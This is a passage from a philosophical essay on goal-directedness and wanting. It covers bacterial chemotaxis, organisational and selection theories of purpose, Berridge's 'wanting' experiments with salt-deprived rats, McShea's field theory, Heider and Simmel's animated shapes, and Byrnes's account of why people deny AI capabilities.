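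The philosopher Hans Jonas suggested one in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living thing continually replaces the matter it is made of, so it depends on getting more, though not on any particular piece. It has to keep doing this to exist, whereas a torpedo can sit in a store for a year and still be a torpedo. Jonas thought this is why an organism has needs and why things can matter to it. He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but hitting a target makes no difference to the torpedo.

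Jonas's contrast is a little too sharp. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years with almost all of its chemistry at a standstill, and it starts growing again when thawed. But at the temperature of the gut, a bacterium falls apart if it stops rebuilding itself, while a torpedo stays intact without rebuilding itself.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea about cells, which they described as systems that produce themselves. At first they thought this made talk of purposes unnecessary. Varela later changed his mind. In 2002, drawing on Kant and Jonas, he and Andreas Weber argued that a system that produces itself and could fail to do so has a perspective from which some things are good and others bad. Varela's example was bacteria swimming towards sugar. A sugar molecule is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it.

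Organisational accounts of agency state this more exactly. They start from constraints, which are parts that direct a process without being used up by it, as a pipe directs water. In *E. coli*, the membrane keeps the cell's chemicals together, enzymes make the membrane, and ribosomes make the enzymes. This takes energy, and some of it comes from sugar that the cell reaches by swimming, using filaments and receptors that the ribosomes also made. The parts therefore maintain one another, which is called organisational closure, and swimming helps to maintain the parts that make it possible. By contrast, the torpedo does nothing to produce its microphones or rudder, and it destroys both if it reaches its target.

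This difference is real and needs no vital force. It separates bacteria from torpedoes, but not organisms from machines in general, because a robot factory that mined its own ore and made all its own parts would also have closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept in *A Matter of Time* that this test is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine, although they think that an organism's purposes come from within and a thermostat's from its user.

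It is harder to say whether closure explains why a goal is the bacterium's own, or whether its supporters have simply decided to use "own" for goals that help a system to survive. The antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, is a difficult case for them. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne describe how the males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed in the gut and die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer. If any animal has goals of its own, mating is surely one of the male's, yet pursuing it does more than anything else to end his self-maintenance. Some organisational theorists reply that the organisation in question continues from parents to offspring, but mating then maintains a line of animals rather than the male that wants to mate.

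Closure seems to explain how things can be good or bad for a bacterium, but it doesn't yet explain wanting. A lawn also produces and maintains its own parts, so a drought really is bad for it, yet Searle still seems right that calling it thirsty is a figure of speech.

### Chemicals that are no use as food

Experiments by the biochemist Julius Adler in the 1960s suggested that metabolism doesn't guide a bacterium's swimming, although we might expect it to if the bacterium's goal is its own because of its metabolism. Adler put thin tubes of various chemicals among *E. coli* and later counted how many cells had swum inside. He reported in 1969 that the bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could hardly use, including D-fucose, which closely resembles the sugar galactose. They were indifferent to other chemicals that they used readily, and mutants that couldn't digest galactose still swam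 towards it. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the attractants themselves and not any benefit they get from them.

Like the torpedo, the bacterium has a sensor connected to its steering and an energy supply that plays no part in setting its direction. D-fucose attracts the bacterium as the ship's noisy decoy attracts the torpedo.

Adler's finding does not refute the organisational account. The receptor that responds to D-fucose also responds to galactose, which *E. coli* is much more likely to meet, and swimming towards galactose helps to keep a normal cell alive. Supporters can therefore say that a cell swimming towards D-fucose is trying to feed and failing. But this cell's swimming does not help it survive, so they have to appeal to what such swimming normally achieves. The cell's present organisation may not determine what is normal. If someone moved a colony to a dish with D-fucose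 but no galactose, and kept it alive on something else, its swimming would never again lead to a usable sugar.

In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated a very simple cell that steered by its metabolism, with no separate receptors for food. A product of its metabolism affected how often it tumbled, so anything that helped the metabolism made the cell keep going and anything that harmed it made the cell turn. This was enough for the cell to move towards resources and away from poisons. A cell like this would not follow D-fucose unless it could use the sugar.

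Real bacteria have something similar. Besides the receptors Adler studied, *E. coli* has one called Aer, which responds to changes in the reactions that supply the cell with energy and helps the cell find places with a suitable amount of oxygen. Jonas's view fits this case better, because the signal that guides the cell measures how well it is keeping itself going.

However, if that is what makes a goal the cell's own, *E. coli* has its own goal when it swims towards oxygen but not when it swims towards galactose, which is hard to believe given that it uses the same filaments and the same CheY for both. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low would also have a better claim to its goal than a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Supporters of closure would reply that the robot does not make its own battery. This is true, but the reply appeals again to the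 organisation of the whole system rather than to the mechanism that guides its movement.

### Goals from a history of selection

In another theory, the bacterium's goal depends on its ancestry. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that behaviour is for the sake of a result if it tends to produce that result and occurs because of that tendency. This doesn't require the future to affect the past. *E. coli* has a galactose receptor today because the receptor led earlier cells to galactose, and those cells left more descendants. Ruth Millikan later built a theory of purpose on such histories. In her view, the purpose of a part or a behaviour is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it has been reproduced.

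The theory easily handles the cases that were problems for the organisational account. Swimming towards D-fucose is a mistake, because finding D-fucose is not what helped earlier cells. The male antechinus has the goal of mating because his male ancestors all mated, regardless of how mating affected them.

It also helps with Scheffler's problem, that a system's behaviour and wiring can fit several goals equally well. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this points them down towards the low-oxygen water they need. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up towards oxygen that can kill them. We could say that their goal is to follow the field, in which case they succeed in both places. Millikan would say that their goal is to reach water with little oxygen, because reaching it kept their ancestors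 alive.

The same reasoning applies to the torpedo. The navy kept the design because it hits ships, so a torpedo that hits a decoy has failed. But this makes the torpedo and the bacterium more alike than Jonas or Fulda would accept, since both have their goals because of what earlier versions achieved. We could still call the bacterium's goal its own because nobody intended it, but then "own" would mean only that the goal isn't anybody else's.

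The main objection to the theory is that it makes goals depend entirely on the past. If molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a living *E. coli* cell, the copy would swim towards galactose and thrive, but on Millikan's theory it would have no goals because it has no ancestors. Donald Davidson raised the same issue with a story about a man's exact double, which forms when lightning strikes a swamp. Millikan accepts that such copies would have no goals. This may be tolerable for bacteria, but it is much harder to accept that an exact copy of the coffee drinker would reach for the cup without wanting coffee.

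The organisational account is more plausible for the copy, and the selection account is more plausible for the antechinus. Perhaps the organisational account describes what is good for a system at present, while the selection account explains why it has the parts it has. The state of this cell's receptors explains why it tumbles now, without any appeal to selection or closure.

### The dispute over agency

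DiFrisco and Gawne rely on the selection account when they charge that biological agency is as empty as the old vital force. They argue that apparent goal-directedness comes in only two kinds. Some animals with complex brains represent their goals in their minds. In all other cases, goal-directedness is an adaptation, which natural selection produces and feedback mechanisms carry out. They think this leaves nothing for agency to explain. For example, saying that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will go wrong.

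They also object to the claim that the organism as a whole causes what its parts do. To test whether one thing causes another, an experimenter has to change the first separately, and nobody can change a whole cell without changing its parts. Research on chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, supports them because Alon and colleagues made progress by changing the amounts of particular proteins.

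Defenders of agency disagree about what it is. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh define it, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, as a system's capacity to "participate in its own persistence, maintenance, and function" by regulating itself in response to conditions. They argue that agency fills gaps in gene-focused explanations of how traits develop, are inherited and first arise. *E. coli* meets their definition when it adjusts the tags on its receptors. But CheR and CheB fully account for that adjustment, so it doesn't support the claim about gaps. Sultan says the wider hypothesis is testable. To show it, she and her colleagues would need a case in which their approach predicts something that mechanisms and selection together do not.

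The science writer Philip Ball makes a more modest claim in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He agrees that agency arises from ordinary mechanisms and that some of its supporters have claimed too much, but he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne are wrong to treat it as a rival explanation. He sees agency as a phenomenon like photosynthesis, and nobody rejects photosynthesis just because it consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons. He also denies that goal-directedness is simply adaptation. Selection gave foxes the ability to chase hares, but it does not explain how they do it, just as it does not explain vision without optics.

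Ball is right about that last point. Selection explains why *E. coli* has integral feedback, and the feedback explains how the cell finds food. But DiFrisco and Gawne never denied that we need to study mechanisms. Their remaining disagreement with Ball is over whether the mechanisms in a fox, a bacterium and a white blood cell have enough in common to justify a shared name and theory.

One of Ball's examples suggests how to find out. He compares a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to a fox chasing a hare, and says that feedback between sensing and movement guides the pursuit. But a phage can't propel itself, and drifts until it bumps into a bacterium. A white blood cell does crawl after its target. Both catch the bacterium, but only the white blood cell changes course when the bacterium does. DiFrisco and Gawne had demanded that anyone who attributes a goal link it to something detectable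 besides the outcome, and doubted that this was possible without appealing to selection. A feedback loop seems to meet that demand. This gives some support to the idea that simple organisms have goals, though the feedback loop explains the behaviour and the word "agency" adds little.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell goes further than Ball. He defines agency as the capacity to act for reasons of one's own, and thinks all living things are causes in their own right. We would say that a person made her coffee, not that her atoms did. He and his colleague Henry Potter accept that a proper theory of agency doesn't exist yet, and Potter thinks the first step is to find ways of measuring the different dimensions of agency.

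Fulda argues that such a theory should identify the physical arrangement that makes something an agent and show that explanations in terms of goals are indispensable. He thinks closure achieves the first but undermines the second, because once we have described the mechanism, the goal seems unnecessary. Walsh's approach begins with what organisms do and treats goals as basic, but it doesn't identify the physical arrangement that makes goals possible. Fulda proposes to combine the two approaches, using goals to pick out which systems are agents and closure to describe how they work.

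His argument that goals are indispensable rests on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, because it would have had to do so to catch the gazelle. But we can also work this out from the mechanism, since the equations for *E. coli* imply that the cell would have drifted the other way if the sugar had been on the other side. Talk of goals is useful because it applies equally to a cheetah and an amoeba, whose mechanisms are very different. Dennett gave the same reason for saying that the stockbroker wants to buy shares, and that reason doesn't require an extra cause in either case.

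Okasha distinguishes four things that biologists might mean by calling an organism an agent. In the weakest sense, an agent is something whose behaviour has a cause inside it. A rat that presses a lever is an agent in this sense, but a rat whose paw a scientist is moving is not. In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them. Economists require consistent choices, and many philosophers require beliefs, desires and intentions. *E. coli* easily meets the first two standards, but so does a thermostat. Okasha thinks that the bacterium fails the last, and that everyone in the debate would agree that it doesn't swim towards oxygen because it believes the oxygen is there and wants to reach it. He adds that none of the four meanings captures the independence people have in mind when they say organisms, unlike thermostats, are agents.

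## Rats that suddenly want salt

Rats are more likely than bacteria to have desires, and neuroscientists can interfere with a rat's brain to see how its behaviour changes. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) made rats seek out something they had only ever found disgusting.

Twelve female rats learned what each of three metal levers signalled. Soon after one lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered a solution three times as salty as the sea straight into the rat's mouth. Another lever, in the opposite wall, was followed by a sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

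After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that trigger the brain's signals for a salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and ignored the third one, so the drugs had not made them more attracted to levers in general.

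The researchers waited until then to give the rats the salt again. They used slow-motion video to count the tongue movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant, and found forty times as many as on any earlier day. Signs of disgust fell by more than half. That night the rats drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 normally. Once they had recovered from the shortage, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

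In 2012 the neuroscientist Roy Wise wrote that the rewarding effects of a food or drug yesterday establish today's craving for it. If that were the whole story, the rats should have avoided the salt lever until they had tasted the salt and enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge think that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted, and that their brains worked out afresh how attractive that taste was in their present state. They use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out a term for later rewards, it says that

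V = r + log κ,

where V is the attraction of the lever, r is its learned value and κ is the effect of the present bodily state. Suppose that r is −2. In the normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and V stays at −2. If a shortage raises κ to 20, its logarithm is about 3 and V becomes 1. But if the same 3 were added to the third lever, whose learned value is 0, that lever would become more attractive than the salt lever. So κ has to apply only to signals for salt, and the formula does not explain how the brain picks them out.

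The distinct signal seems to matter. In other experiments, rats that had to work out which action would get them salt did so only after tasting it again in the new state.

The researchers also examined the brains of 21 other rats, divided among four conditions. They measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. In rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt, Fos was 1,700% above normal in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. It was more than 450% above normal in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the neurons that release the chemical dopamine. The salt shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer places. The four groups averaged only about five rats each, and measuring Fos can't establish whether the neurons' activity made the rats approach the lever.

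Anyone who knew about the injections could have predicted these rats' new interest in the lever, though knowing their past experience of salt would not have been enough. This differs from the everyday idea that Byrnes described, in which a wanter is unpredictable by its own nature. In the wild, the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II produce the same appetite for salt. Elephants in Kenya reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to rocks where they have found salt.

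### "Wanting" in quotation marks

Robinson and Berridge attribute the lever's new attraction to incentive salience, the process that makes the smell of coffee tempting. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) calls this process "wanting", with quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary desire. Ordinary desire is usually conscious and depends on beliefs about what actions will achieve, whereas "wanting" can occur without consciousness or such beliefs. The two normally occur together, and "wanting" makes the desire feel urgent.

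Cocaine users' choices did not match their reports in an experiment where they could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had been trying them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In another study, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and would have paid more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

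An older theory held that animals act to get rid of an unpleasant state such as hunger. Berridge describes several findings that it cannot easily explain. Dogs that received all their daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk would go directly into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Powers could accept these results, since in his theory animals control what they perceive, and they perceive the taste of milk more readily than its calories. He would have more trouble explaining why a rat short of salt gnaws a metal lever, which does nothing to correct the shortage.

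### Removing dopamine and raising it

The salt experiment separates "wanting" from past pleasure, but not from present pleasure. More than 80% of the rats showed the tongue movements that rats make in response to a pleasant taste while they were still looking at the lever. Perhaps they approached the lever because it had become pleasant.

Other experiments test this by changing the amount of dopamine and recording the animal's facial expressions. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers put the taste directly into the animal's mouth because, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, an animal's approach to food reflects how much it "wants" the food as well as how much it "likes" it.

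Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips normally when sugar solution entered their mouths. Berridge had expected them to stop enjoying sugar, as he and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). The rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that neither pleasure nor learning about rewards depends on dopamine.

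*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of this research, reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, but does not reliably make them "like" it more. Berridge describes an experiment in which injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, made rats work harder only during a sound that signalled a reward. Opioids can double or triple a rat's "liking" for sugar, but only when they act on a few spots in the brain, each about a cubic millimetre in size.

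A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what it enjoys, but people can tell us what they enjoy. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek out such things.

This counts against Morillo's theory, which identified desires with pleasure and pleasure with the release of dopamine. If Berridge and Terry Robinson are right about learning, it also counts against Schroeder's theory, which identified desire with the learning that dopamine drives.

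### What else dopamine might do

Many neuroscientists think dopamine drives learning. They hold that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and that the animal uses this difference to correct its expectations. The simplest form of this account does not explain the salt experiment, because the rats had not yet received any salt that was better than they expected.

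Supporters of the learning account can add the state of the body to their models. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* does this by measuring how far the body is from its ideal state. The same mouthful of salt then counts as a reward when it brings the body closer to that state and as a punishment when it moves the body further away. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* adds the assumption that animals use taste to predict such changes, which helps to explain why salt delivered straight to the stomach affects them differently from salt they taste. To predict the rats' first approach, such a model would also have to include a memory of which taste the lever predicted, which would make it quite close to Berridge's own explanation.

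*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) argues instead that dopamine governs how much energy an animal is willing to spend. When food is freely available, changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers, but when the better food takes work, more dopamine makes the animal work harder for it. This explains the results with rats that run or press levers for food, but it less easily explains why rats would go from avoiding a lever to chewing it.

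Dopamine's role in the salt experiment is also unclear. "Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium" reports that shutting down the nucleus accumbens reduced animals' motivation to get salt, but that blocking only its dopamine receptors did not affect their appetite for it. "Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation" notes that salt-deprived mice ate less salt when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons, but that silencing the pathway from the region containing those neurons to the nucleus accumbens also reduced salt intake. These findings don't show how an animal reacts to a lever it has learned to avoid, but they mean that the brain state behind the rats' change in behaviour may not depend mainly on dopamine.

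*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that dopamine can change wanting without changing liking, but treats this as an exception that arises mostly when drugs or experimenters interfere with the brain. It says that we normally want things because we find them rewarding. This may well be true of most desires, but two processes that almost always work together can still be separate, and the only way to find out whether they are is to interfere with one of them.

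Terry Robinson and Berridge say that most researchers who study pleasure in the brain no longer think dopamine causes it. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, a more recent statement of their theory, keeps the claim that dopamine produces "wanting" and discusses how far it extends to opioids. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine's main role is in "wanting", learning or effort.

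### A logical being and a bear

The salt rats knew both before and after the injections that the lever meant a mouthful of very salty water. The injections changed whether they cared. The biologist Daniel McShea thinks that caring is always separate from knowing in this way, and in *Machine wanting* (2013) he argues that a machine of pure logic would want nothing. A logical argument leads from propositions to other propositions. Wants are physical things or events, so no chain of logic can end in one.

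On his web page *Teleology*, McShea imagines a purely logical being in the woods as a bear charges at it. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it. But it cannot deduce that this matters, so it stands there. McShea takes this view from David Hume, who held that reason only serves the passions. A frightened person also reasons about the bear, but she reasons because she wants to survive.

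I think this is right about logic, but it rules out fewer machines than it seems to. An engineer could build a robot that runs whenever it concludes that something is about to eat it. It would run because its legs were wired to respond to that conclusion, not because a logical rule required it. McShea could reply that the robot is not a machine of pure logic, but the same would be true of every machine that acts on its conclusions, and we can't use his argument to tell which of those machines want anything. He does not claim that no machine could want something. He thinks an ordinary computer might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants, although a new kind of hardware might be necessary.

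McShea's own account of wanting is part of a general theory of goals that he has developed with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) argues that anything with a goal moves inside a larger physical structure, a field, that directs it. A sea turtle can find its way back to the beach where it hatched because the earth's magnetic field guides it wherever a current carries it. Dung beetles use the light of the Milky Way to roll their balls away from the dung pile in a straight line, and they became disoriented when experimenters fitted them with shields that hid the sky. Babcock and McShea think the animal's brain is necessary but only responds to the field, which does all the directing.

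McShea and Babcock apply the same idea to wants in *Elusive but everywhere*, an essay for Aeon. They suggest that a want is a large pattern of activity in the brain, and that the smaller circuits for thinking, speaking and moving lie inside it like eddies in a river. The river carries each eddy along, though the eddy also moves in its own way.

None of this requires a vital force or an acausal ground. McShea says reductionists can treat direction by a field as shorthand for what the parts do. He and Babcock also think a person can be free in a deterministic world, because being free means being directed by one's own wants. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) add that an external field can give something a goal, but that it needs the right layers of internal structure to direct itself. This self-direction is one way to describe the independence Okasha found missing from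 the usual definitions of an agent.

It is less clear that fields add anything to the causal explanation. Babcock and McShea are right that the sound in the water contains information about where the ship is and the torpedo's circuit doesn't, but the feedback account already included the sound. The torpedo with crossed wires heads away from the ship through the same field of sound, so the field can't be the only thing that directs it.

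Babcock and McShea's theory also counts many things as fields, including advertising, the law and the mosquitoes that drive caribou across the Arctic. They accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed to a very small degree. They reply that "mechanism" is just as broad a term, which is fair, but a biologist who proposes a mechanism has to say which parts do what. According to a description of their grant, the John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose Agency and Field Theory*, more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and how it directs.

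The theory's most definite prediction is that the brain structures behind wants are larger than the systems for thought and action and contain them. McShea and Babcock admit that there is little neurological evidence for this. They suggest that dopamine might form such a field, and it does act on large areas of the brain. But it acts through receptors on particular neurons, and an injection into one small region is enough to change how hard a rat works for a reward. If a small group of cells turned out to control much larger systems through long fibres, McShea and Babcock would be wrong about the brain, but that would be no reason to conclude that rats don't want salt. How the cells are connected seems to matter more than whether one group surrounds another.

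### Wanting to stop

Doctors have sometimes changed what a person wants by stimulating the brain directly. Berridge describes a man who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens. When his doctors first switched it on, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its famous cathedral and planned to go. He went the next day. He might have gone anyway, and one case proves little. But his wish to see the cathedral resembled an ordinary conscious desire, and it appeared when the stimulation began.

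Together with the work on rats, this is good evidence that the states that drive pursuit are physical and that researchers can find and alter them. Someone could still say that the brain only releases a desire that comes from elsewhere, as Driesch said entelechy could act only when the right salts were in the water. They would need to name something rats or people do that the state of their brains does not explain.

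"Wanting" may not be all that people mean by desire. In their theory of addiction, Terry Robinson and Berridge propose that in some people repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. The effect can last for years, even if the drug gives less and less pleasure. Such a person may sincerely want to give up the drug and still "want" it intensely whenever she sees it. Her wish to give up is also a desire, and presumably a state of her brain. But Berridge thinks desires of this kind depend less on dopamine, and the experiments with levers and sugar were not designed to find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts wishing never to have been born among the states that people call desires. Nobody can pursue that, so a study of pursuit would miss it.

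The rats also cannot tell us whether they felt a longing for salt. Some scientists conclude that we should not attribute emotions to animals. Berridge replies that we cannot be certain what other people feel either, so requiring proof only for animals is a double standard. He thinks psychologists can work out the rules that govern "wanting" without knowing what it feels like to the rat.

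## Moving shapes that seem to want things

People also see wants where there are certainly none. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and moved them a little between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 women undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened.

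Only one student described the film almost entirely as geometry, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The men fight, the girl hides in a room, and the first man follows her in and tries to corner her. The second man gets the door open, the couple escape, and the first man smashes up the room in a rage.

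Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked about their characters and motives. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 thought that the disc had gone into the house for protection. The students agreed closely, but they had been told to see the shapes as people, so only the first group's answers show that viewers do this unprompted.

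Presumably none of the students believed that cardboard has desires. They may just have chosen the easiest description, as Heider and Simmel did when they wrote that one triangle "chases" another, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated. But that doesn't explain why it is so much easier to describe the film in terms of aims.

### Which movements look like wanting

Heider and Simmel thought viewers look for the origin of each movement. When the triangle and the door move together, the movement itself doesn't show which is pushing the other, yet the students always saw the triangle move the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the triangle often moves alone and the door never does. They expected that if the door had moved alone and the triangle hadn't, the door would have seemed to push the triangle.

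The motive viewers see in a movement also depends on what else is happening. When the disc enters the house during the fight, 11 of the 14 students in the first group who explained the move said the disc was hiding or running for shelter. The large triangle makes the same movement soon afterwards, and all nine who explained that move said it was going in after the disc. Heider and Simmel compared this to two animals running in single file. If a dog is behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit is behind a big one, we see it following.

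Many later researchers kept using the original film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, so some of their results could depend on its peculiarities. Simpler displays let researchers change one feature at a time. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two almost identical displays of moving circles, but only in one does the red circle seem to want to catch the green one. In 2009 the psychologists Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl asked people to spot one disc pursuing another among several that moved at random. People found the pursuer easily when it headed almost straight for its target, but often missed it when its direction varied more, even though it was still closing in.

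Infants also seem to connect goals with direct routes. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed one-year-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then took the barrier away. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it took a new, straight path. Infants who had watched the same jumps with no barrier in the way showed no such difference. The first group apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route available, not to repeat its earlier movements.

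In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported that unpredictability also makes people more likely to attribute humanlike minds to things. They proposed that people attribute such minds to computers, pets and gods partly because they want to understand, predict and control what is around them. In a later chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz calls the desire for predictability and understanding a major determinant of this tendency. On this view, we credit an erratic computer with a mind because we hope to anticipate what it does.

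A route to a goal can be direct and still unpredictable. Suppose a mouse is on a tiled floor, with cheese five tiles to the east and five to the north, and it moves one tile at a time in any of four directions. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes of ten moves, and 252 of them end at the cheese. Someone who knows that the mouse wants the cheese and won't waste steps can tell where it will end up and rule out more than 99.9% of the routes, but can't tell which of the 252 it will take.

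### Children and vital power

Young children seem to distinguish between explaining something by a vital force and explaining it by a want. In 1993 the Japanese psychologists Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano asked children questions about the body, such as why we eat every day, and offered three answers to each. For that question, one answer was that we want to eat tasty food. Another was that the stomach takes in vital power from the food. The third, a mechanical explanation, was that the stomach and bowels change the food's form so that the body can take it in.

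Six-year-olds chose vital power more often than either a mechanical explanation or one in terms of desire, while eight-year-olds mostly chose the mechanical one. The children chose from explanations they were given, so the study shows only what they found plausible. The younger children also seem to have understood vital power as something like a fuel, which the body gets from food and uses up, and not as something mysterious or uncaused.

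### From surprise to a self

Byrnes means something else by "vitalistic force". He admits he borrowed the term without knowing whether the vitalists used it the same way. He has revised his account several times since 2024, and its current title is *Intuitive Self-Models 3: The Active Self*. It starts from the idea that the brain constantly builds models to predict what its senses will detect next.

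Byrnes compares how people predict a rock, the specks on an untuned television and a live mouse. The rock stops surprising people once they have handled it for a while. They can't predict the specks, but the specks don't matter, so people soon stop paying attention to them. The mouse keeps their attention, but they can't predict its movements in detail however long they watch it. At best, their brains can learn what mice typically do and expect this one to keep surprising them.

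We then treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as we describe our own reactions when we call a joke funny or a film scary. Byrnes calls the property vitalistic force. A complicated clockwork machine may be just as hard to predict, but we don't attribute vitalistic force to it, because we explain our surprise by our ignorance of its gears. Byrnes suggests watching an animation of the molecular machinery in a cell and then trying to imagine a worm as a vast collection of such machines. The worm no longer feels alive in the same way, though its behaviour is no easier to predict.

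Byrnes's definition of wanting adds that the result is predictable. An observer can't predict the mouse's exact path but can predict that it will tend to end at the cheese.

Byrnes thinks a toddler probably learns this pattern from people and animals and then finds it in her own mind, although he allows that the order could be reversed. Suppose the idea of a biscuit occurs to her, she likes it, and she starts thinking of ways to get one. She cannot predict which plan will come to mind, but she can predict that her plans will tend to end with a biscuit. This fits the pattern, so she comes to think of something inside her as wanting the biscuit. Byrnes calls this supposed thing the Active Self, though until January 2026 he called it the homunculus.

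The Active Self seems unpredictable by nature, so we cannot intuitively see its actions as determined by earlier causes. *Intuitive Self-Models 8: Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases and that makes people want food. Someone who learns about it may feel that the hormone is controlling her like a puppet. She may be more offended to hear that her love of justice depends in a similar way on other neurons, probably a centimetre or two from those that detect ghrelin. Byrnes believes that both desires do have these physical causes, and that the causes seem to threaten our freedom only because of how we picture the Active Self.

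The same picture affects how people describe conflicting motives. A woman in bed says she wants to get up but the pillow is too soft. In Byrnes's view, both the thought of herself getting up and the feel of the pillow attract her. Only the first is a thought about herself, so only the first seems to come from the Active Self, while the pillow seems to pull on her from outside. Similarly, a smoker who is trying to quit may empty her father's bag to reach a cigarette, put everything back, and then say she did it without thinking.

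### "It's just mathematics"

Byrnes uses this account to explain why some people are sure that no AI system could ever invent new technology, or make a plan and foresee what might go wrong with it. They say that AI is "just math". He thinks they see vitalistic force in a human scientist but not in a program running on a chip, so they conclude that the program must lack the scientist's abilities. They also suppose that anyone who disagrees must see vitalistic force in the program and so must not understand how it works. They don't consider that someone might see no such force in the scientist either.

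One reader replied that a single line of mathematics can describe a thermostat, and that the line is useful because the device keeps a room at a certain temperature. "It's just mathematics" is true of the thermostat, but it doesn't show that the thermostat can't control the temperature. To show that a machine cannot do something, a critic has to identify what its mechanism lacks. Some critics of AI try to do this, and Byrnes's diagnosis does not apply to them. He does not survey what the other critics think, and he says he is answering one bad argument, not proving that such machines are possible.

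His point is about what machines can do, not whether they are conscious or whether we should care about them for their own sake. People easily confuse these questions. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, note that people who attribute agency to something also tend to attribute experience to it. They suggest that these attributions have partly different sources, and that a wish to predict a thing draws attention to its agency, while a wish for company draws attention to its feelings. Someone could therefore accept that a program can plan as well as a scientist and still doubt that it feels anything.

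### Does surprise explain it?

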